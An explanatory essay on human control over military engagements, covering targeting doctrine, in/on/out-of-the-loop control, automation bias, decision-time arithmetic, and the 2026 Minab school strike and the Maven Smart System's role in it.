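# What Human Operators Can Know, Decide and Refuse in Military Engagements

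## The operator's place between detection and strike

Human control over the use of force is the principle that people, rather than machines, should decide when to use a weapon. Since 2014, states have debated it in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. In 2019, the government experts in those talks affirmed that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons. They left open what type and degree of control this requires in practice, as Boulanin, Davison and colleagues recount in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020). Many armed forces give the simpler answer that a person must approve the strike.

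The operator is the person who reviews, approves or carries out a particular engagement, meaning one use of a weapon against one target. The commander is the officer who orders the engagement, often as one of many. Operators' working conditions vary widely. An air-defence crew may have seconds to decide whether the object on its radar is an attacking aircraft or an airliner. Staff at a headquarters may spend minutes or days on targets proposed by analysts or by a decision-support system, which is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the formal decision to a person. In both settings, the value of the approval depends on whether the operator can judge the engagement and stop it.

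The laws of war set the standard for that judgement. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and aim only at military targets. An attacker must also weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and may not go ahead if the harm would be excessive in comparison. An attacker must also do what is feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Distinguishing and verifying targets depend mostly on facts, while weighing civilian harm requires a judgement that facts alone do not settle.

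### A planned strike

The targeting cycle is the sequence from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. For US forces, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides it into six phases, some of which can run at the same time.

Targeting starts with a commander, who sets objectives, priorities and the criteria for attack. Suppose the objective is to ground an enemy air force. Intelligence analysts study that air force as a system, including its runways and fuel depots, and look for the parts whose loss would damage it most. A target developer then creates an electronic folder for each candidate target, listing its function, exact location, aim points and relevant legal information.

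Next, intelligence agencies may vet the target to check that the developer has characterised it correctly. Vetting is optional, and the doctrine reserves it for targets that carry a high risk of error or may serve civilians as well as soldiers, because the agencies could not vet everything. The commander is not bound by the agencies' doubts. Validation is a firmer check, in which a board or similar body confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance and that attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the force's own orders on when, against whom and with whose approval it may use force. A lawyer advises the commander and staff on both. The staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools, and a candidate that turns out to belong on it should go no further.

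Planners now match weapons to the target and estimate the collateral damage for each option. Under the doctrine, the decision cannot rest on a casualty figure alone. If the likely harm exceeds a threshold set for the theatre of war, the Secretary of Defense or the President makes the decision.

At the end of this work, the commander receives a prioritised list of targets and a briefing on the plan. The commander can approve, reject or change the list, so one approval may cover a great many engagements, each of which the commander knows mainly through other people's summaries.

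The unit that receives the order works through a final set of steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For a planned target, these mostly confirm what others have already decided, though they can lead to a change or cancellation. The unit continues to identify the target during the engagement in case something at the scene has changed. A pilot who sees a bus pull up beside a targeted fuel depot therefore has, in principle, both a reason and an opportunity to stop. After the strike, assessors judge the damage and may recommend another attack, so an early mistake about the target can lead to a second strike.

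Targets that appear without warning go through the same steps much faster. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can find, identify and attack a target by itself, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that coordination and approval will then be much shorter. Analysts and lawyers have less chance to catch an error than they might in a planned strike, and the decision depends more on the guidance the commander gave beforehand.

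### An air-defence engagement

An air-defence crew has to get from detection to launch while the target is closing in. An older US Army manual, *FM 44-100-2*, describes the sequence for Patriot, a mobile missile system used against aircraft and ballistic missiles. The radar searches its area, detects an object and begins a track, a running record of the object's position and movement. The track goes to the battery's control station, where a computer processes it and the object is labelled unknown, friendly or hostile. An object labelled hostile can then be engaged. The computer sends a launch command to a launcher, and the system steers the missile towards the target until the missile's own seeker finds it.

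People can intervene when a target is labeled and again at launch. The manual provides two voice lines between battery and battalion, one for intelligence and radar reports and one for engagements, so the crew can question a doubtful label before anyone fires. Depending on how the system is set up, it either fires only after someone approves or fires unless someone stops it.

The crew may also need permission from elsewhere. Engagement authority is the power, held by a named rank or post, to order or permit an engagement. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020) places it with the commander of the joint force, who can delegate it downwards, as far as the leader of a team with Avenger, a short-range missile system, when an air battle intensifies. The manual lists the difficulties of exercising this authority, which include little time between detection and engagement, crowded airspace and an ambiguous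 picture of what is in it. It also names two opposing dangers, shooting down friendly aircraft and failing to stop a real attack. An air-defence operator has no safe default, because holding fire on an incoming missile may let it kill the people below, whereas an attacker who holds fire on a fuel depot usually loses only time.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe these arrangements by the person's position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a human supervisor stops it. With the human out of the loop, the system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without anyone approving or supervising each engagement.

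On-the-loop weapons are neither new nor rare. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with supervised defences against incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft. People write the rules for such a system, decide when to turn it on, watch it work and can turn it off, but do not press a button for each target. Once the human is out of the loop, any remaining control comes from choices people made earlier. Boulanin and colleagues mention limits on the type of target, the area and the length of the operation, and measures to keep civilians out of the area. The person who activates the weapon still does not know exactly what it will strike, or when.

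These terms describe a person's position but not what the person does there. Someone can be in the loop and know almost nothing about the target. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, by Noel Sharkey, offers a more detailed scale with five levels, adapted from research on how people supervise machines. Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a non-governmental group of experts.

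| Level | Division of work | Position of the human | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person thinks the target through before starting an attack | In the loop | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists possible targets and a person chooses among them | In the loop | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Software picks one target and a person has to approve it | In the loop | Unacceptable |
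| 4 | Software picks the target and a person has a short time to veto it | On the loop | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software picks the target and attacks it with no human involvement | Out of the loop | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3, in which a person approves a machine's proposal, even though most people would picture this as the safeguard. The reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants: an operator who receives one answer tends not to look for evidence against it. At level 4 the short deadline makes this worse, and the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the law's presumptions in favour of civilians. Sharkey also has doubts about level 2 when the software ranks its list, because a hurried reviewer may simply take the target at the top. Levels 2 and 3 are therefore closer than Sharkey's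 verdicts imply. A reviewer with an hour and the original imagery can arguably judge a single proposal better than a reviewer with half a minute can choose from a ranked list.

Sharkey also sets conditions for the person in control, including full awareness of the target area at the time of the attack, time to deliberate and a means of aborting quickly. Horowitz and Scharre had already objected to a nearly identical list, which Sharkey's committee put to the UN talks in 2014. They point out that nobody has had a perfect live view of the target since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone after throwing it. Almost every past use of force would fail this standard, so it cannot show what is new about autonomous weapons. The objection counts against the word "full" and against any general demand for recall after launch. It is much weaker against a demand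 for some means of stopping before launch, because a person holding a stone can also decide not to throw it.

### Meaningful human control

The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It expresses the demand that human involvement in the use of force be informed, timely and effective. Other wordings include "appropriate levels of human judgment", used in the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09.

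Horowitz and Scharre explain the word "meaningful" by what it excludes. A person in a closed room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on has no meaningful control, even though a human fires every shot. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft too distant to see also reacts to a signal from a machine, perhaps within seconds, but combines that signal with knowledge of the missile, the likely targets and the situation to judge whether the shot is lawful and appropriate. From cases like these, Horowitz and Scharre derive three components of meaningful control: operators make informed and conscious decisions; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the action is lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, let them control it effectively.

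Horowitz and Scharre do not expect each person in the chain to have complete information. A pilot can rely on a target that others have developed and checked, as long as this reliance does not become blind trust. The two are harder to tell apart when software, rather than a person, has done the earlier work.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from a philosophical theory of moral responsibility. On this theory, people are responsible for an act if the process that led to it could respond to reasons for acting otherwise, and if that process was their own. Applying this theory to people and machines working together gives two conditions.

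Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first condition tracking: the system must respond to the human reasons that matter and to the facts those reasons depend on. If children were at the target, the system would detect them and the attack would change. A record of correct answers does not prove that a system meets this condition. They cite an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves and huskies without error by detecting snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. An operator who had seen only its successes would have had no reason to suspect this flaw.

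Tracing, the other condition, requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, if a system leaves its operator no choice at the critical moment, the operator may be at fault for not having checked it beforehand. If no reasonable check would have revealed the problem, responsibility falls on the people who designed or maintained the system.

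On this account, the reasons the system tracks need not be the operator's, and the person to whom its actions are traced may be an engineer. A weapon could then be under meaningful human control even if the operator who approves the shot contributes nothing to that control. This view of responsibility for a whole system is defensible, but it leaves open whether an operator who gave a particular approval made a decision.

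Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, extend the demand for meaningful control to decision-support systems, where a person can by design accept, revise or reject every recommendation. They argue that this formal power erodes when time is short. The situation may impose the time limit, as in nuclear early warning, where a missile typically arrives within half an hour of launch. Superiors may also create the limit by pushing staff to keep pace with the software, in which case they could lift it.

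Horowitz and Scharre's components cover information, design and training. Sharkey adds time and a means of aborting. Neither list includes the authority to decide, without which even a well-informed operator cannot act on what they know. With authority added, the lists suggest a four-part test. An approval is a real decision only if the person has adequate information, time, authority and a usable way to say no. Information is adequate if it lets the person apply the three legal duties to this target, knowing what others have and have not checked. Saying no includes declining, aborting, holding fire and sending the target back for more checks. In a planned strike, one person seldom has all four. The analyst knows the target best but cannot bind the commander. The commander has the authority but sees only a list. The crew can hold fire but depends on others for most of what it knows. An air-defence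 crew may have both the authority and the controls, but only a label on a screen to go by and a few seconds to question it.

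## What the operator must know before approving

The legal duties to distinguish, verify and weigh come down to five practical questions about each engagement:

- What is the target, and what makes it a military one?
- How old is the evidence, and do separate pieces of it come from separate sources?
- Who is inside or nearby?
- What will the weapon do where it lands, or if it misses?
- How reliable is the system that proposed or labelled the target, in the conditions of that day?

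Operators rarely find the answers themselves, and Horowitz and Scharre accept that operators can rely on other people's checks. But an operator who does not know which questions someone has answered, or when, cannot tell whether anyone checked the target or everyone assumed someone else had.

### Perceiving, understanding and foreseeing

In 1995 Mica Endsley, later chief scientist of the US Air Force, divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what it will do next. For an air-defence operator watching an aircraft on radar, the first level is reading its height and speed correctly, the second is recognising that it is following an airline route towards an airport, and the third is expecting it to land in a few minutes. An operator who misreads the height can reason soundly from that mistake and still fire on an airliner.

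Operators can detect a target without knowing what it is. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Image-recognition software from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, detected a nearby vehicle that the American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the three men inside were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. Two died and the third lost an arm. The software had helped the Americans detect the vehicle, but the commander did not learn from this who was in it. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

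Old evidence causes trouble at the first level, because the operator can see a clear image with a high-confidence label that shows a place as it was years ago. It is harder to judge whether reports are independent, because two that agree look like confirmation even when the second analyst copied the first one's database entry. Both problems contributed to the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three people. The New York Times (2026) recounts that the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and ordered the strike.

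To answer the questions about bystanders and the weapon, the operator must predict what will happen at impact. People move after the last image is taken, and a weapon's effects can reach well beyond the aim point. The Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports a case of such wide effects in the Iranian town of Lamerd in February 2026. UN investigators concluded that US missiles had scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and a residential area, killing 22 people. US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, denies responsibility. Regardless of who fired the missiles, an operator approving such a weapon needs to know how far the pellets spread as well as where the missile will land.

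An operator needs to know how reliable a system is in the day's conditions. Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The software may have improved since then, but an operator who remembered only the overall figure on a foggy day would have thought it at least twice as accurate as it was.

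### What "90% accurate" leaves out

Even a correct accuracy figure can mislead an operator. In an invented example, software screens 1,000,000 people, 3% of whom are fighters. It correctly flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Everyone else | 48,500 | 921,500 | 970,000 |
| Total | 75,500 | 924,500 | 1,000,000 |

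The software flags 75,500 people, of whom 27,000, or about 36%, are fighters. The other 48,500 should not be on the list. They are the majority because there are about 32 non-fighters for every fighter, so wrongly flagging a small share of non-fighters adds more names than correctly flagging most of the fighters.

An operator looking at one flagged name needs to know what share of flagged people are fighters, which here is 36%. A developer could honestly call this software 90% accurate because it catches 90% of fighters, or 95% accurate because it sorts about 948,500 of the million people correctly, but neither figure gives that share. By the second measure, software that never flagged anyone would be 97% accurate. To raise the share from 36% to 90%, the software would have to wrongly flag about 3 in every 1,000 non-fighters instead of 50.

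The share of flagged people who are fighters also depends on where the software is running. With the same error rates, it would be about 89% in a population where 30% are fighters, and about 5% where 0.3% are. A good result in one district therefore may not carry over to the next. Similarly, in air defence, every "hostile" label is wrong on a day when no enemy aircraft are flying, however well the system did in trials.

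A second check can help a great deal if it is independent. Suppose a human reviewer makes mistakes at the same rates as the software, but for unrelated reasons. From the 75,500 flagged people, the reviewer would approve 24,300 fighters and 2,425 others, so about 91% of the approved names would be fighters. But the reviewer would also let 2,700 more fighters go. If the reviewer instead works from the same records as the software and always agrees with it, the reviewer's approval leaves the share at 36%.

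### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school stood on the same block as a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's parallel military force, and had once been part of the base.

The Associated Press, in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, reconstructed the morning using satellite imagery, video and accounts from people in touch with the victims' families. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. At about 9:40, school staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began calling parents to collect their children. Some families were still waiting when the missiles hit.

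Nobody has established a final death toll. Some reports give Iranian state media's figure of 168 as the total, while others give it as the number of children killed, in addition to 14 adults. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, spent months matching names to identities, so its count is the most reliable available.

| Who counted | Dead | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
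| Iranian officials, March | At least 175 | Most | The New York Times |
| Iranian state media | 168, or 182 with 14 adults added | "Most", or 168 | Associated Press and CNN |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 | Newsletter writer Zev Shalev |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | At least 123 | Associated Press |
| UN investigators | 157 | 123 | Newsletter writer Zev Shalev |

As of 26 November, the Pentagon had still not published its findings (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). US officials have conceded little on the record. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). President Trump first blamed Iran. In July he told an interviewer that he did not think there could be a conclusive report (Cohen, CNN,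 *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

Nearly everything known about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials talking to journalists. Their accounts mostly agree, but many seem to be describing the same unpublished inquiry, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in findings published in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's view that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. This does not mean that anyone knew there were children inside, since someone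 can deliberately aim at a building they have misidentified.

The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report. The mission had written to Washington three times without a reply, so its report is a better source on what the missiles hit than on what happened inside the US targeting process.

### How the school stayed on the target list

Satellite images showed that the building's use had changed. The New York Times examined them and found that a fence had separated the building from the base by 2016. The watchtowers were gone, three public entrances had opened, and a sports field had been painted on the asphalt. In March, people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told the newspaper that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the US military, still listed the building as a military target when it passed its data to Central Command. They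 said officers there used the data to create the coordinates for the strike, but they did not yet know whether the DIA had held newer information.

A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that other staffs and agencies never learned of it. This was because the analyst recorded the change in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database entry.

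That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In July, a group of Democratic senators cited the 2019 note in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). The letter repeats press reports, so it is not independent evidence of the note.

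The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that an image from 2018 already showed a football pitch, playground markings and brightly painted walls. If both reports are right, the old imagery probably showed a school too. Newer pictures alone might not have prevented the mistake, because somebody still had to check the label against them. In Endsley's terms, the failure would then lie at the second level as well as the first.

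The most serious allegation is that senior officers bypassed warnings about the age of the intelligence on possible targets in Iran, as three sources told CNN in July. *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that the officers had received messages that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets, according to *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026). Two of the sources said that the commanders went ahead for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

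As reported, these warnings were about old data and did not mention a school. If the sources are right, the commanders knew that nobody had recently confirmed the target, though they may not have known it was wrong. The lack of recent confirmation matters more for a fixed building than for an incoming aircraft, because the building would still have been there the next day. The senators also point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

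It is unclear whether Central Command asked for the optional vetting of the intelligence behind its targets. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping the vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

The military has also been slow to investigate. Assessment after a strike has three stages, and staff completed the first two within a week. In the third, DIA analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, and that Central Command had restricted access to interviews with the people involved. Access to those interviews might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid the same error. A US official replied that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage, and that the two could not run at the same time. One of Cohen's sources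 disputes this.

The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that, by October, senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, which took place on 3 November. By comparison, after a US missile killed 10 civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Defense Department took responsibility and gave details within a month.

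### Whether people or software failed

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, also blamed people that month, citing former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. Analysts had missed subtle changes in the satellite images, and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

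In September, Bloomberg attributed a larger role to software, citing people involved in the internal review. Military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, included it among the recommended targets for the first day. According to the sources, as relayed by EconoTimes, some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. Some had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab.

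Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The officials named overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. The Pentagon itself has published no finding, so Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI is overstated.

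The March and September reports conflict less than their headlines suggest. People and an old database produced the false label long before Maven recommended anything. Bloomberg's sources were also explaining why nobody caught it. If staff believed the software had checked the age of the intelligence, they misunderstood their own system and may have taken its recommendation as independent confirmation when it only repeated the original error. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, warns that software can give an old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence".

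No one has shown that staff would have checked more carefully without Maven. The planners of the Belgrade bombing had no such software, yet they too assumed that somebody else had verified the site. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors when it merely copies existing military tasks.

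A person's approval of the strike doesn't settle much either, because it depended on the building's old classification. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, but no report suggests otherwise.

### Who could have seen the error

The analyst who wrote the 2019 note saw the change, but the note never reached the target database. The people who reviewed the site in later years could also have corrected the entry, as could the DIA, although Iran's navy had not been among its top priorities. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Investigators have been examining that agency's work as well.

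At Central Command, the officers who created the coordinates were responsible for checking what the DIA sent them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill posts.

Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti's sources thought the reviewers would have had little reason for doubt unless they compared new images with old ones. If something had looked odd, they could have requested a computer comparison of the images, but it is not known whether anyone did.

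Military lawyers were in a similar position. Just Security points out that a legal review that started from a false classification would not have exposed the error. A lawyer could still have asked when anyone had last confirmed what the building was.

No civilian-harm specialists reviewed the site, though they might have been more likely to look for a school. Central Command's team of these specialists had shrunk from ten people to one under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts, according to Bloomberg's sources. The no-strike list offered little protection either. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that staff there knew the list was out of date, and that the cuts stopped work to update it.

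If CNN's sources are right, the senior commanders had the best opportunity to intervene, because they had been warned that the intelligence was old and had the authority to hold back the affected targets until someone had rechecked them. They could have done this without recognising the school themselves.

The crews who launched the missiles probably had the least chance of spotting the mistake, since they could not tell from coordinates what a building was for. There may have been one more chance to catch it after the first impact. UN investigators counted two missiles and Just Security three, while the Associated Press could not verify a number. In Just Security's account, the head teacher moved pupils into a prayer room after the first explosion, and the second missile hit that room. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that the laws of war require an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack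 once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Nobody has yet said publicly whether anyone was watching the site between the impacts, or could have stopped the missiles that followed.

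## How much time the operator has

Operators run short of time either because a weapon is closing in on them or because commanders want them to review more targets than they can examine properly. When a missile is fired at a ship, its speed and distance determine how long the crew has to respond. Commanders at a headquarters set the deadline themselves when they decide how many people to assign and how many targets to strike each day. Planners could have spent another day checking the school in Minab, for example.

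### When an incoming weapon sets the deadline

An air-defence crew's time to decide begins when the radar detects an object and ends at the last moment when a launch would still succeed. For a missile flying straight at the crew at a steady speed, the time available is:

decision time = (detection range − minimum intercept range) ÷ target speed − system time

The minimum intercept range is the shortest distance at which the defenders can still stop the missile safely. System time is the time the equipment takes to form a track plus the time the interceptor takes to fly to the meeting point.

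In an invented example, a radar detects a missile 25 km away, and the crew has to destroy it no closer than 5 km. The system needs 22 seconds, 12 for tracking and 10 for the interceptor's flight. At 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile covers the 20 km in between in about 67 seconds, which leaves the crew about 45 seconds to decide. At 900 metres per second it takes 22 seconds, which leaves the crew no time. Tripling the speed cuts the missile's travel time by two thirds but removes all of the crew's time, because the system still needs 22 seconds.

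The crew has 45 seconds only if it faces a single missile and fires once. If the crew wants to be able to fire again after a miss, the first interceptor has to meet the missile farther out. With an interceptor of the same speed and five seconds to recognize a miss, the crew has about 21 seconds to decide on the first shot. If eight missiles arrive together, an operator who considers each separately has less than six seconds for each, even without a second shot.

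Armed forces can give a crew more time by preparing in advance, for example by equipping it with a longer-range radar. Detecting the faster missile at 50 km would give the crew 28 seconds. On the day of the attack, though, the crew must work with the equipment it already has.

Some real systems have even less time. Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis system complete engagements in seconds, according to *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a proposal from the US policy group ARI. Defences against rockets and mortar shells intercept them within seconds of detection. Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles against anti-tank weapons, have milliseconds to respond.

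If nobody can decide that fast, requiring a person to approve every shot guarantees that the missile gets through. Armed forces therefore put a human on the loop, as a supervisor with a veto. This gives the supervisor no extra time, because a veto, like an approval, has to come before the launch, but the system can fire without an answer. People have to do most of the careful thinking earlier, when they set the system's rules. During the operation, the supervisor can still switch off the automatic mode in response to slower signs of trouble, such as friendly aircraft entering the area.

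This arrangement is easiest to defend when the target is a shell or a rocket with nobody on board. Aircraft may carry passengers, but they are often slower than missiles and visible from farther away, so a missile's deadline does not automatically apply to them. If the radar detected an aircraft 100 km away flying at 250 metres per second, the crew in the example would have about six minutes. The crew would have less time if it had to stop a bomber before the bomber released its weapons.

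ARI wants US law to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and defences against incoming munitions would be exempt. The figure comes largely from studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of their surroundings, and their understanding kept improving up to about seven seconds. But a driver can look up and see the road, while an operator with a doubtful label on a radar screen may have to call another unit to resolve it. Five seconds would therefore give the operator enough time to notice a recommendation, but rarely enough to check it.

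### When the workload sets the deadline

Staff who review planned targets work to a different sum:

review time per target = reviewers on duty × hours worked ÷ number of targets

Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day at 30 minutes each takes 500 hours of work. That would take about 21 people working 24 hours without a break, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 1,000 in under six hours.

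The armed force controls every quantity on the right-hand side. It can assign more reviewers, spread the strikes over more days or attack fewer targets. Analysts take years to train, so a headquarters may be short of them when a war starts, but that shortage also results from earlier staffing decisions.

Commanders may have good reasons to hurry. If they delay striking a missile launcher, it may fire first, and the people it kills count as much as those a mistaken strike would kill. This risk justifies a faster review of the launcher, but not of a warehouse on the same list.

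Published target counts give a rough idea of how many staff a half-hour review would need. For the US campaign in Iran, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the first-day figure, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House total for the first 38 days. Airwars compiled Israeli announcements about Gaza and Lebanon, and Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?* used other Israeli announcements from the first days in Gaza.

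| Campaign | Targets struck | Average per day | Reviewers needed at any time, at 30 minutes a target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, first 24 hours (2026) | Over 1,000 | 1,000 | About 21 | CSIS |
| Iran, first 38 days (2026) | Over 13,000 | 342 | About 7 | Klare |
| Gaza, first 100 hours (2023) | 3,600 | 864 | About 18 | Elliott |
| Gaza, first 23 days (2023) | 11,000 | 478 | About 10 | Airwars |
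| Lebanon, first 24 hours (2024) | 1,600 | 1,600 | About 33 | Airwars |

These numbers are too low for a real headquarters, where several specialists look at each target and staff also examine candidates they later reject. If three people each spent half an hour on every candidate, and they approved only one candidate in three, the first day in Iran would have needed about 190 people on duty instead of 21. A force that attacks 1,000 targets in a day could have a staff that large.

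The staff also did not have to do all of this work on the day of the strikes. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the opening attack on Iran followed months and in some cases years of planning against those targets, as New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury* reported. A count of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours therefore does not show that anyone rushed the reviews. Lack of time is also a poor excuse for errors in targets chosen long before.

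### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, which US forces used in Iran, lets a small staff handle many targets. In CSIS's description, the software gathers feeds from drones, satellites, radar and other sources on a single map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models find possible targets and mark them with yellow boxes. When a user selects one, the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, taking into account time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Staff used to transfer this information manually between eight or nine separate systems.

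The best-known estimate of the savings comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the software. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history.

Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked on the system, and watched one exercise in June 2023. The interviewees knew the software well, but many had a stake in its success. The corps achieved the result in exercises, which progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. An exercise can show how fast a cell works, but a wrong label there does not kill anyone. The comparison is also about the cells' efficiency and does not establish that 20 people caught as many mistakes as 2,000.

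Army leaders hoped that the software would let firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting decisions to reject a target as well as decisions to strike one. If a 20-person cell took on that goal and everyone in it did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That may be long enough to dismiss an obvious false detection, but it is too short to find out how old the evidence is and who is nearby, unless somebody has already done so.

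Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has made a still larger claim. He is quoted in an opinion article published by Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, as saying that preparing 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and took one person two weeks in 2026. On a 40-hour week, the 2003 figure is about 50 to 100 hours of work per target. In 2026, a person working 12 hours a day for all 14 days would have had about ten minutes per target. Sankar sells the software and has reason to stress the contrast, but if his figures are right, most of the human work on each target has gone.

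It is less clear how much Maven raised the pace of the war itself. CSIS calls the 1,000 targets of the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the software existed. Yet Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Cooper of Central Command described the opening of the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq. If US forces managed about half as much in 2003, Maven cannot have increased their capacity to strike a prepared list tenfold. Maven probably helps more with finding and processing new targets once a war has started.

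That makes the later weeks more revealing than the first day. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reported 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, or 500 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that after three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. The prepared list must have been running down by then, so staff presumably had days or hours, rather than months, to check the targets they were adding.

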